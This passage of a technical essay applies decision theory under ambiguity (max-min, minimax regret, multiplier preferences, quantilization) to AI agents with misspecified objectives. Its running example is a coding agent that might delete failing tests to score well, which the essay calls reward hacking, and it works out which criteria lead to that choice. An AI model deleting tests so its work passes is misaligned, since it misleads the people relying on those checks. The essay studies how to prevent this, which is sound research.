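The proof shows that, under certainty-independence, adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to V, and multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies V by that number. Uncertainty aversion makes the value of a mixture at least the average value of its parts. A function with these properties that never falls when payoffs rise must be the minimum of expectations over some convex set of probability distributions. The 1989 theorem also supports the older minimax rule that Abraham Wald proposed for statistical decisions without a known prior.

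### From unknown odds to unknown objectives

Ellsberg's players know what they want but not the odds. An agent with a misspecified objective may know exactly what its actions will do but not what they are worth. The theory can cover this case if "which objective is true" becomes part of the state of the world. An option a then pays R(a) in the state where R is the true objective, and 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions over objectives. If the designers exclude no distribution at all, the worst one puts all its weight on a single objective, and the rule becomes

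V(a) = min over R in ℛ of R(a),

where ℛ is the uncertainty set, the collection of objectives against which the agent protects itself.

In the coding example, the lowest values are 1, 2 and 3 for the honest fixes and −50 for deleting the tests (plan D), so the agent picks plan C. The lava-avoiding robot in the inverse reward design experiments also followed this rule.

A smaller set gives a less extreme rule. Suppose the designers think the probability that D is worth −50 lies between 5 and 20 percent. At 20 percent, the expected value of D is 10 − 60 × 0.20 = −2, so the agent still chooses C. If the range is 5 to 10 percent, the expected value of D is at least 4, and the agent deletes the tests. In both cases the agent acts like an averaging agent that uses the highest probability in the range.

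*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) applies this approach to unknown payoffs. In its example, a player chooses between two transparent boxes of colored marbles. She can count the marbles of each color but does not know what the blue ones pay, so a worst-case valuation favors the box without them. As she learns the payoffs, the distributions in her set become more similar and the minimum matters less, until she behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. A coding agent that never gets feedback on deleted tests cannot shrink its set this way.

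The translation to objectives also needs assumptions that the urn case does not. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that no action could bring about. Here, one such assignment would produce a welcome deletion in the states where the team hates deletions. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that such axioms are more compelling when the states are naturally given than when an analyst has constructed them. Because a list of candidate objectives is constructed, the axioms support max-min less here than they do for urns.

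The other assumption is that the objectives share a scale. Averaging needs only a common unit, but max-min also needs a common zero. Adding 100 to every value under the pessimistic objective doesn't change how that objective ranks the plans, but it makes C worth 103 and D worth 50 under it. The lowest values of C and D are then 3 and 10, both from the optimistic objective, so the agent deletes the tests. The same shift wouldn't change an averaging agent's choice, because it raises every plan's average equally. In the example, the objectives agree on the values of the honest fixes, which rules out such a shift. Without that agreement, someone would have to name an outcome that counts as equally good under every objective, and that choice could decide what the agent does.

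### Planning with a set of rewards

Agents that act over many steps face the same problem in a larger form. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which each action yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state with known probabilities. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, work that first appeared in 2009, replace the single reward function with a set of feasible ones. Linear constraints define the set, for example "deleting a test is worth between −50 and 10" or "a thorough fix is worth at least as much as a quick one." Since a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure μ, the max-min policy solves

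max over μ of min over r in ℛ of Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a).

If the reward for each state and action has its own independent range, the worst case is every reward at the bottom of its range, and the agent can plan as usual with those values. When constraints link the rewards, the planner uses linear programming to find the answer in rounds. In each round, it computes the best policy against a short list of reward functions, then finds the feasible reward function that is worst for that policy and adds it to the list. It stops when that function is already on the list.

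If the true objective is in ℛ, the policy earns at least its worst-case value over ℛ. But this guarantee can be a poor trade, because the planner will give up any amount of value under the other objectives to raise that minimum slightly. Xu and Mannor therefore compute all the efficient trade-offs between performance under the designers' best guess and performance in the worst case. If the best guess in the coding example is that D is worth 10, deleting the tests with probability d earns 3 + 7d under the best guess and 3 − 53d in the worst case, so each point gained under the best guess lowers the worst-case value by about 7.6 points.

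### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier prefer a different criterion, which Savage suggested without endorsing it. The *regret* of a policy under a reward function r is the gap between what it earns and the most that any policy could have earned under r. The agent minimizes the largest regret over the uncertainty set:

min over π of max over r in ℛ of ( max over π′ of r(π′) − r(π) ).

Suppose D is worth either 10 or −50, and the agent chooses D, deleting the tests, with probability d and chooses C otherwise. If D is worth 10, the agent's regret is 7(1 − d). If D is worth −50, its regret is 53d. The maximum regret is smallest when these two values are equal, at d = 7/60, or about 11.7 percent.

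| Policy | Lowest true value | Regret if D = 10 | Regret if D = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| D with probability 7/60 | −3.18 | 6.18 | 6.18 |
| Always D | −50 | 0 | 53 |

The number 7/60 is also the probability of disaster at which the averaging agent switches policy, because both calculations balance a possible loss of 7 against one of 53. Above that threshold, the averaging agent never deletes the tests, but the regret-minimizing agent still deletes them in more than one attempt in nine. In the bad case, the regret-minimizing agent earns −3.18 on average, compared with 1.17 for the base policy, so it is reward hacking.

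This happens because regret counts missed gains as well as losses. If the proxy scored D at 100 and the designers accepted this as the best case, always choosing C would risk a regret of 97, and the agent would delete the tests 65 percent of the time. That is a serious weakness for an agent with a misspecified proxy, because it has least reason to trust a very high score for a rare option. Max-min avoids this problem because it ignores the best case.

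Minimax regret does better than max-min when some losses are unavoidable. Suppose that under one objective the release fails and every plan is worth −100. All four plans then have the same worst case, so max-min ranks them equally. Regret under that objective is zero for every plan, so minimax regret ranks the plans by their regret under the other objectives.

Minimax regret also has the odd property that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, gives a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. If only one faith is available, the largest regret is 19 for a secular life and 1 for the faith, so minimax regret favors the faith. If all the faiths are available,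 following one of them risks a regret of 20, while a secular life still risks 19, so minimax regret favors the secular life. With more than 20 faiths, this holds even if the agent can choose a faith at random. Nehring defends this kind of dependence on the menu, arguing that choosing one god means acting on a hope that the evidence supports no better than its rivals, an objection that arises only when the rivals are available. For a coding agent, though, adding a plan that nobody intends to carry out can change which plan the agent executes.

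Minimax regret is also harder to compute. Max-min with uncertain rewards reduces to linear programs, but Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, cite a proof that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. The adversary must commit to one reward function for the whole process, so the planner cannot solve the problem one step at a time. Their method first lists the nondominated policies, those optimal for at least one feasible reward function. The adversary's comparison policy must be one of these, and each requires only a small linear program. Random problems with 64 states had on average 2 nondominated policies when the reward had two free parameters, 760 when it had six and 6,116 when it had eight. Finding them took about 22 hours in the last case. Regan and Boutilier later concede, in *Robust Online Optimization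 of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, that there are usually too many nondominated policies for the method to keep its advantage. They instead add and remove policies as they learn more about the reward.

They accept the extra computation because regret helps the agent choose which questions to ask. In their first paper, the agent can ask a user whether a reward is above some number. Analysts can rephrase this as a *standard gamble*, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes, which also puts one person's rewards on a single scale. The agent asks mainly about rewards that are very uncertain and that matter to its current policy or to the adversary's. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while 68 percent of the original uncertainty remained. In a server-allocation problem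 with 900 combinations of state and action, it asked about only 12 percent of them, compared with about 68 percent for an agent that chose its questions by worst-case value.

These figures are optimistic because the simulated users always answered correctly and the true reward was always in the set. The advantage makes sense, because an agent only needs information that could change its policy. In the coding example, it needs to know whether D is worth more than 3, but the difference between 0 and −50 doesn't affect its choice.

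### Who chooses the set?

Max-min seems to solve one difficulty with priors. Once −50 is on the list for D, adding −500 or −5,000 makes no difference, because the agent has already rejected D. But the agent's choice also depends on the worst cases listed for the other plans. If a careful designer adds an objective under which any of the honest fixes might cause a fault worth −100, and leaves D at −50, the agent deletes the tests because nobody listed a worse outcome for that plan. Max-min favors options whose dangers nobody has thought through, and those are often the unfamiliar options that the designers feared.

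The set can also be too narrow. Sims made this complaint about research on monetary policy in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). Economists were protecting central banks against errors in the coefficients of simplified models while assuming away the questions he thought mattered most: whether inflation affects output in the long run, and whether a central bank could lose control of deflation. He warned that talk of robustness could draw attention away from the uncertainties that are hardest to model. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons have a similar problem. If none of those comparisons involved deleted tests, all the models may overrate deleting them, in which case even the lowest score will be too high.

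Another difficulty is that the size of the set reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how much she dislikes not knowing, as Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) point out in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*. A designer who finds an agent too timid can shrink the set until the agent behaves well, but the smaller set no longer describes what she believes. One way to constrain the choice is to include every model within a fixed KL distance of a reference model, though someone still has to choose the distance.

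### Paralysis and the option of doing nothing

If the designers correct their oversight by adding a −100 case for D as well, every plan has the same worst case and max-min gives no guidance. This problem comes from letting the adversary put all the probability on any one objective, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does not require. Suppose the designers say only that an honest fix has at most a 1 percent chance of being worth −100, and that D has at most a 20 percent chance of being worth −50. In the worst case C is worth 0.99 × 3 − 1 = 1.97 and D is worth −2, so the agent chooses C. Bounds like these are easier to justify than exact probabilities, but they still require judgments about how likely disasters are, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

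Adding a harmless option replaces paralysis with inaction. If leaving the tests failing is worth 0 under every objective, and every other plan is negative under at least one, the agent does nothing. This happens because someone assigned inaction a certain value of 0, which the axioms don't require. If the failing tests are holding up a security patch, doing nothing could be the most dangerous plan, and the uncertainty set should include objectives that score it that way.

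Gilboa and colleagues consider a health official who must decide on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with no reliable figures for either. They describe two common approaches, which are to keep to a default practice unless there is good reason to leave it, or to choose the option with the best worst case. They admit that the first legitimizes status quo bias and that the second violates one of Savage's most appealing axioms. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that a machine could also use a default, falling back on a set policy when its set of models becomes too large.

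The default can also be the base policy, in which case the agent maximizes its worst-case improvement over that policy. Copying the base policy gives an improvement of 0 under every objective in the set, so the agent never does worse than the base policy under any of them. Plain max-min does not guarantee this. For example, it ranks a policy worth 2 under both of two objectives above a base policy worth 5 under the first and 1 under the second, because the worst case is 2 rather than 1. If the first objective is true, the agent does worse than the base policy by 3.

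In the coding example, this version makes the agent delete the tests (D) with probability 0.01, as often as the base policy does, and choose C the rest of the time. D's unknown value then contributes equally to both policies and cancels, so the improvement over the base policy is 1.30 whatever D is worth. The agent copies the programmers' occasional deletions because, if deletions turn out to be good, leaving them out would reduce that improvement. But if D is worth −50, this policy's expected utility is only 2.47, while always choosing C would give 3.

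### Whether worst-case choice is rational

Sims also argues that max-min is only a shortcut for suggesting priors a decision-maker might overlook, not an improvement on expected utility. One of his reasons is that it can lead to guaranteed losses. Suppose the player with the 40 to 60 percent range owns two tickets, one that pays $100 if urn B yields black and one that pays $100 if it yields red. If she judges each ticket on its own, she values it at $40 and will sell it for $45. She ends up with $90 for a pair that was certain to pay $100. She can avoid this loss by valuing the tickets together, since the pair pays $100 even in the worst case. An agent that applies max-min separately to each decision makes the same mistake, so it should apply the rule to its whole policy.

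A second charge is that max-min violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that outcomes two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008; revised 2009) illustrates the consequences with an urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. A max-min player would rather win 10 on black than on red, but if yellow also wins, she prefers red, because red and yellow together make up exactly 80 balls. Suppose she can pay 3 in advance to make yellow a winning color. She will then learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, choose between black and red. She pays and plans to choose red, but if the price had been above 3.33, she would have declined and planned to choose black. Yet once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in money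 she has already spent. She must therefore either let a sunk cost decide or reconsider and risk reversing her own decision.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think such choices would embarrass people once someone explained them, and conclude that the underlying preferences are irrational. Their critique does not extend to minimax regret. Gilboa and colleagues reply that consistency is only one part of rationality. Someone who has never heard of "cydophines" or "abordites" could assign a 72.3 percent probability to all cydophines being abordites and satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but would have no reason for choosing that number. They argue that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational, and people have to trade consistency against justification. Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

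Their own account of Ellsberg's bets is more useful for the coding agent. They suggest that people dislike unknown odds because in ordinary life an opponent may have rigged them, and that people wrongly carry this sensible caution over to urns that nobody has tampered with. An optimizer with a flawed proxy is closer to the rigged case. Its search picks out the plans that the proxy overrates, much as an opponent might fill the urn after hearing the bet.

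However, the comparison supports less caution than max-min prescribes, because searching over plans does not make the worst objective any more likely to be the true one. So the agent has good reason to distrust a plan that scores far above anything people normally do, but much less reason to assume the worst about an ordinary fix.

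## Constraint and multiplier preferences

Max-min expected utility requires a set of probability distributions but does not specify how to choose it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent build the set around a *reference model*, a single probability distribution that the decision-maker considers a good approximation but does not fully trust. She wants a choice that would still do well if the truth were somewhat different. The idea comes from *robust control*, a branch of control theory that designs rules to work even when the equations behind them are slightly wrong.

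Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, set this up as a game. The decision-maker chooses a plan, and an imaginary adversary distorts the reference model q into another model p that makes the plan look as bad as possible. Without any limit on the adversary, this would be max-min over everything the reference model considers possible. The limit uses the KL divergence between p and q, and it can take either of two forms. Under *constraint preferences* the adversary has a fixed budget η:

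V(a) = min over p with KL(p ‖ q) ≤ η of E_p[ u(a) ].

Under *multiplier preferences* the adversary may choose any p but pays θ for each nat of divergence:

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[ u(a) ] + θ · KL(p ‖ q) }.

A larger θ penalizes distortions of the reference model more heavily, so it represents more trust in that model. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets the penalty as a measure of plausibility. The decision-maker considers every model, but takes a model less seriously the further it is from her best guess.

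For an agent with a misspecified objective, the states of the world are again the candidate objectives, and u(a) gives the value of plan a under each one. The divergence compares beliefs about objectives, unlike the KL penalty in language-model training, which measures how far a policy has moved. Suppose the coding agent's reference model again assigns a 90 percent chance that deleting the tests (plan D) is worth 10 and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −50, for an average of 4. Plan C, the best honest fix, is worth 3 either way, so the adversary cannot lower its expected value by changing the probabilities.

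### How the adversary tilts the odds

The multiplier problem has an exact solution. The adversary picks a probability p(s) for each state s, and these must sum to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for that requirement, setting the derivative with respect to p(s) to zero gives

u(s) + θ · ln( p(s)/q(s) ) + θ + ν = 0.

Solving for p(s) and choosing ν so that the probabilities sum to 1, we get

p(s) = q(s) · exp(−u(s)/θ) / E_q[ exp(−u/θ) ].

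This is *exponential tilting*. The adversary multiplies each state's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially as utility falls, then rescales. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, borrow a description of it as a statistical version of Murphy's law. Putting the tilted probabilities back into the criterion gives the value of the plan:

V(a) = −θ · ln E_q[ exp(−u(a)/θ) ].

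For plan D this is −θ · ln( 0.9 · exp(−10/θ) + 0.1 · exp(50/θ) ).

| θ | Worst-case probability of −50 | D's expected value at those odds | Penalty added | Value of D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | −48.69 | 21.50 | −27.19 | C |
| 50 | 26.9% | −6.17 | 5.74 | −0.43 | C |
| 100 | 16.8% | −0.10 | 2.20 | 2.10 | C |
| 177 | 13.5% | 1.91 | 1.09 | 3.00 | about equal |
| 200 | 13.0% | 2.17 | 0.95 | 3.12 | D |
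| 1,000 | 10.6% | 3.67 | 0.17 | 3.84 | D |

As θ grows, the agent approaches ordinary averaging, and as θ shrinks, it approaches max-min. It switches from C to D when θ rises past about 177. There, the adversary's distortion lowers D's expected value to 1.91, but the criterion adds back a 1.09 penalty for the distortion, which brings D level with C's 3. A multiplier agent can therefore choose a plan that has a lower expected value than the alternative under the agent's own worst-case model.

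For large θ, the value is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2θ, and the formula is exact when utility is normally distributed. D's variance is 324, so at θ = 200 the approximation gives 3.19. The exact figure, 3.12, is lower because the exponential gives extra weight to rare, severe losses like D's.

### The same game with a budget

A constraint agent adds nothing back. It rejects D once the adversary's budget is large enough to raise the probability of −50 above the averaging agent's threshold of 7/60, or about 11.7 percent. The divergence between probabilities of 11.7 and 10 percent is only about 0.0015 nats, so any budget larger than that rules D out.

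That distortion is very small. If the two sets of odds described a repeatable event, it would take about 680 independent observations to accumulate one nat of evidence for one over the other. Economists, including Hansen and Sargent in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use this kind of calculation to decide how much robustness is reasonable, but a coding agent that never finds out what its deletions were worth has no such data.

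A Lagrange multiplier, θ, links the two criteria. In the constraint problem, θ is the rate at which the plan's value falls as the adversary's budget, η, grows. Hansen and colleagues prove that for every η there is a θ at which the multiplier problem has the same solution, both for the decision-maker and for the adversary. Going from θ back to η also requires that it make no difference which player moves first.

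Economists use the link between the two problems to avoid solving the constraint problem directly. Over many time steps, a constraint agent has to track how much of the adversary's budget is left, while a multiplier agent does not. The slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), by Hansen and Sargent, give a recipe: fix θ, solve the multiplier problem, compute the divergence of the worst-case model, and try another θ until the divergence equals η. Hansen and Sargent find the constraint version more interesting because a budget keeps the same statistical meaning across different sets of plans, whereas the same θ can imply very different divergences depending on the utilities and the available plans.

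### Why the two can disagree

The link between the constraint and multiplier criteria holds at the plan the decision-maker chooses, but the two criteria still rank some pairs of plans differently. Hansen and colleagues state that no θ reproduces the constraint ranking for a given η. In a two-state consumption example, they draw an indifference curve for each criterion through the chosen point, and the curves touch only at that point.

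In the coding example, the worst-case model for D at θ = 200 has a divergence of 0.0047. A constraint agent with exactly that budget faces the same worst-case model, values D at 2.17 and picks C, while the multiplier agent values D at 3.12 and picks D. The theorem still holds because its θ is the one for the chosen plan. The constraint agent chose C, which the adversary cannot affect, so a larger budget would not help the adversary and the matching θ is 0.

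The multiplier agent's choice also depends on the size of the stakes. If every value is halved, C is worth 1.5 and D is worth 5 or −25. The constraint agent's choice stays the same, because its worst-case expectations are halved too. But at θ = 100 the multiplier agent values D at 1.56 and deletes the tests, which it refused to do at full stakes. Whatever θ is, small enough stakes will make a multiplier agent prefer D, while a constraint agent with a budget above 0.0015 never does. θ has the same units as the reward, so engineers who rescale the reward without rescaling θ change how cautious the agent is.

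Randomizing exposes a more serious difference. Suppose the agent may delete the tests with probability d and choose C otherwise. This policy is worth 3 + 7d under the optimistic objective and 3 − 53d under the pessimistic one. The constraint agent's value is a straight line in d, so with a budget above 0.0015 it sets d to 0. The multiplier agent's value is curved. Setting its derivative to zero gives

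d = (θ/60) · ln(6.3/5.3),

or about θ/347, up to a maximum of 1. At θ = 100, an agent that would refuse to delete the tests outright deletes them 29 percent of the time. A small chance of deletion lowers the stakes, and the multiplier agent worries less about its model when the stakes are low. If D is truly worth −50, this policy earns −12.3 on average, compared with 1.17 for the base policy. By the definition used here, that is reward hacking. To stay above the base policy in the bad case, θ would have to be about 12 or less, far stricter than the 177 that suffices when the agent has to pick one plan.

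The randomized solutions also show that the two criteria need not correspond one-to-one. For every θ below 347, the worst-case probability of −50 at the chosen d is 7/60. All these values of θ correspond to the same budget of about 0.0015, at which the constraint agent is indifferent between all mixtures of C and D. An ordinary Bayesian who put the probability of −50 at 7/60 would also be indifferent. In general, when the order of moves does not matter, the robust policy is optimal for a Bayesian who believes the worst-case model. This fits Sims's view that worst-case reasoning is a way of finding priors worth considering.

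### Distrust or risk aversion

The closed form can also describe risk aversion. Since −θ ln(x) falls as x rises, maximizing the closed form is the same as maximizing the expected value of −exp(−u/θ). An agent that fully trusted the reference model but had this more sharply curved utility function would rank plans in the same way. Control theorists call this *risk-sensitive control* and used it decades before economists connected it to distrust of a model. At θ = 100, the coding agent could be refusing to delete the tests because it doubts the 90 percent figure or because it strongly dislikes gambles at those odds.

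QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* works through the equivalence for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic objectives. The adversary adds a shock to each period's random noise and incurs a penalty of θ times the shock's squared size. The robust rule is identical to the risk-sensitive rule with parameter σ = −1/θ. The lecture applies this to a consumer with uncertain income. She saves more if she distrusts her income forecasts, but greater patience would produce the same saving. With parameters fitted to postwar American data, distrust has the same effect on saving as raising her discount factor from 0.9971 to about 0.9995. Distrust and patience imply different asset prices, however.

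So observing an agent's choices may not reveal why it is cautious. The reason matters to designers who have to set θ, because judging how much risk aversion is reasonable takes different evidence from judging how much doubt is reasonable. It also matters when the agent can randomize. A risk-sensitive agent counts its own coin toss as another source of risk, and at θ = 100 it chooses C every time. The multiplier agent that deletes the tests 29 percent of the time takes the coin's probabilities as known and applies the exponential only to the odds of the two objectives.

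### Variational preferences

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, found a general form that includes both criteria:

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[ u(a) ] + c(p) }.

The function c gives the adversary's penalty for choosing each model p. It is convex, never negative, and zero for at least one model. If c is θ times the divergence from q, the result is multiplier preferences. If c is zero within a radius η of q and infinite outside it, the result is constraint preferences, which are therefore a case of max-min. Averaging is the extreme case, where c is infinite for every model except q. An agent whose c is lower everywhere is more averse to uncertainty.

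The axioms are those of max-min, but with certainty-independence relaxed. Maccheroni and colleagues require only that when two options are each mixed with the same sure option in the same proportions, replacing that sure option with another never reverses their ranking. Halving the stakes is the same as mixing each plan equally with a sure value of 0. Under certainty-independence, this cannot change the choice between C and D, and for a constraint agent it doesn't. The weaker axiom applies only when the mixing proportions stay the same, so it allows the multiplier agent to switch.

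Strzalecki shows that, within this large family, only multiplier preferences satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. Max-min preferences can violate it, which is why Al-Najjar and Weinstein's player let a sunk cost influence her bet. A player with multiplier preferences avoids this mistake if she treats each ball color as a state, because the value she assigns to an option is an increasing function of a sum with one term per state. If two options have the same outcome in a state, that state adds the same term to both sums and cannot affect her choice between them.

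Multiplier preferences can still explain why people prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment. Suppose a player's reference model for the unknown urn is 50–50, her utility equals the dollar amount, and θ = 100. A $100 bet on black from that urn is then worth −100 · ln(0.5 + 0.5 · exp(−1)), or about $38. The same bet on an urn she knows is 50–50 is worth $50, because the exponential is applied to uncertainty about the urn but not to known odds.

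### Doubting the prior or the outcomes

The word "model" has so far covered two things that a designer might distrust. Hansen and Sargent separate them using terms from statistics. A *likelihood* is the distribution of outcomes under one model, and a *prior* is the probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to the models. For the coding agent, the prior is the 90–10 odds on what the team wants. The likelihoods are the probabilities of each plan's outcomes, given what the team wants.

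An agent that distrusts only its prior first averages over outcomes within each candidate objective, then tilts the odds between objectives. All the calculations for plan D above work this way. An agent that distrusts only its likelihoods first tilts the outcome probabilities within each objective, then averages across objectives using the original prior.

Whether an agent distrusts its prior or its likelihoods can change what it chooses. In the basic example, D's value is certain once the agent knows which objective is true, so an adversary who can only distort likelihoods cannot change it. An agent that distrusts only likelihoods therefore values D at 4 and deletes the tests, however small its θ. Suppose the agent could also attempt a risky rewrite that the team wants under either objective. The rewrite has the same odds and payoffs as D, since it is worth 10 if it succeeds, which happens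 90 percent of the time, and −50 if it breaks the product. But at θ = 100, the agent that distrusts likelihoods values the rewrite at 2.10, while the agent that distrusts its prior values it at 4.

Hansen and Sargent argue that, when the states are a statistical model's parameters, the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki describe doubt about priors. Robust control was originally motivated by doubt about likelihoods. When the objective is misspecified, the prior over what people want is usually less reliable than the likelihoods, so the coding agent needs a robust prior more. Designers who apply robust control only to the agent's predictions about its environment would not address the misspecified reward.

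An optimizer can also distrust both the prior and the likelihoods, with a separate penalty for each. Suppose −50 is itself an average, because if the team wants the tests kept, deleting them causes a fault worth −500 one time in ten and otherwise does no harm. With both penalties at 200, distrusting the prior alone gives D a value of 3.12, and distrusting the likelihoods alone gives −6.0. Distrusting both gives −13.1, because the adversary first makes the bad objective look worse and then makes it more probable. Hansen and Sargent suggest varying the two penalties and watching how the worst-case model changes to find out which doubts matter most to the decision.

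### When none of the models is right

An agent could also begin with several models and believe that all of them are wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call the models that someone has proposed for a reason *structured*. Around them lie *unstructured* models, which nobody believes in and which serve only to represent ways the structured ones might fail. The agent chooses by the worst case over all models, but each one costs the adversary an amount that depends on its distance from the nearest structured model. With a KL penalty, this simplifies to

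V(a) = min over q in Q of −θ · ln E_q[ exp(−u(a)/θ) ],

where Q is the set of structured models. The agent computes the multiplier value under each structured model and keeps the lowest, so it never has to list the unstructured ones.

Suppose the coding agent's designers have several models, in which the probability of −50 ranges from 5 to 10 percent. D is worth at least 4 under every model, so an agent that applies max-min over this set deletes the tests. Under the new criterion with θ = 100, D's value is calculated from the 10 percent model and comes to 2.10, so the agent chooses C.

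Here the agent goes against a ranking that holds under every one of its models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their family of criteria, an agent always follows such rankings if and only if it uses plain max-min over the structured models. They call that agent neutral toward misspecification, because it guards against not knowing which model is right but not against all of them being wrong. Reward models trained on the same data can share an error, so a designer has reason to want an agent that can sometimes go against a ranking that holds under all of them.

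Under KL and similar penalties, the agent still respects unanimity about bets with the same prizes. If every structured model assigns one event at least as high a probability as another, the agent is at least as willing to bet on the first. C and D have different prizes, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

The same framework allows other divergences. If the adversary's penalty is θ times half the chi-squared divergence, the value under each structured model is the average minus variance/(2θ), as long as θ is not too small. D then falls below C when θ is less than 162. This threshold is slightly lower than with KL because the formula gives no extra weight to rare, severe losses.

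If θ stays fixed, adding structured models can lower a plan's value but cannot raise it. But a designer who has added plausible alternatives may have less reason to fear that something is missing, and could justify raising θ, although the theory does not determine by how much.

### Outcomes the reference model rules out

All these criteria consider only outcomes to which the reference model q gives positive probability. If q gives an outcome zero probability and p gives it any probability, the density ratio is infinite and so is the divergence. The adversary can therefore make a listed disaster almost certain but can't introduce a new one. If 10 and −50 are the only possible values of D under q, no choice of θ or η can bring its value below −50, even if the true value of deleting the tests is −500.

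Suppose the designers do list the possibility, moving a probability of 0.1 percent from the optimistic case to a loss of 500. An averaging agent values D at 3.49 and still deletes the tests. For a multiplier agent with θ = 200, the value of D falls from 3.12 to 0.85, and the agent switches to C. With θ = 100, the value falls from 2.10 to −11.9. The multiplier rule magnifies small probabilities of great harm, so leaving one out affects a multiplier agent more than an averaging one.

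A model with a continuous range of outcomes avoids zero probabilities but may not help much. If D's value follows a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 18, matching the original example, then −500 is possible. But the adversary would need 504²/(2 · 18²), or 392 nats, of relative entropy to move the mean there. At θ = 200 the penalty is 78,400, so the agent behaves as though the outcome did not exist and values D at 3.19.

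When losses have a heavier tail under q, shifting probability toward extreme losses incurs a smaller relative-entropy penalty, which can be too small to keep the plan's value finite. If the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows, E_q[exp(−u/θ)] is infinite for every finite θ and the plan's value is minus infinity. The agent then rejects the plan however much it trusts its model. If every plan has such a tail, the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

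Distrusting the likelihoods can protect against some models that the prior excludes. Hansen and Sargent point out that a prior over an unlimited space of models must give zero probability to most of them, and reweighting the prior cannot make those probabilities positive. Distorting the likelihoods directly can produce many of the excluded models, but it can only move probability among outcomes that the original likelihoods allow.

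They also mention other distance measures that would fit the framework, including the *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on how far probability has to move between outcomes and can therefore allow for outcomes that have zero probability under the reference model. They prefer the KL family because it is easier to compute with and has a direct link to statistical tests. To use the Wasserstein distance, the coding agent's designers would have to say how far a loss of 500 is from a loss of 50 and know enough about the unlisted failure to place it on that scale.

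## Quantilization

Constraint and multiplier preferences cannot protect an agent against a failure that its reference model rules out. A *quantilizer* relies on a base policy and on the assumption that the proxy is roughly right, on average, about what that policy ordinarily does, so it doesn't need a list of possible failures.

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their probability under the base policy. With q = 1, it copies the base policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the base policy sometimes takes.

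Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2015 while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her workshop paper, presents it as a precise form of *satisficing*, which means settling for a plan that is good enough. Ordinary satisficing does not specify which acceptable plan to choose. A coding agent told to accept any plan that scores at least 3 could still delete the tests, because that plan scores 10.

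For q = 0.5, the top half of the base policy's probability consists of plan D (deleting the tests) at 0.01, plan C at 0.19 and plan B at 0.30. Dividing each by 0.5 gives the quantilizer a 2 percent chance of choosing D, 38 percent for C and 60 percent for B. If the cutoff falls partway through a plan's probability, the quantilizer keeps only the part above the cutoff. With q = 0.3, it keeps all of D and C but only 0.10 of B's 0.30.

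### Two properties and their proofs

A q-quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does. This follows from the construction, since each action keeps at most its base probability π₀(a), and the agent then divides by q:

π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over actions gives

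Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer incurs at most 10 times the base policy's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. No weaker restriction would guarantee this, because if a policy took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy, a cost on that action alone would exceed the bound.

A q-quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy that respects the cap. Each action can have probability at most π₀(a)/q, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy reward under these constraints by giving the top-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next one, and so on until the total reaches 1.

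A small KL divergence from the base policy does not guarantee such a cap. A policy that deletes the tests in 10 percent of cases and otherwise copies the base policy has a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from it, compared with 0.69 nats for the 0.5-quantilizer, but deletes the tests five times as often as the quantilizer does.

### Quantilization as a max-min choice

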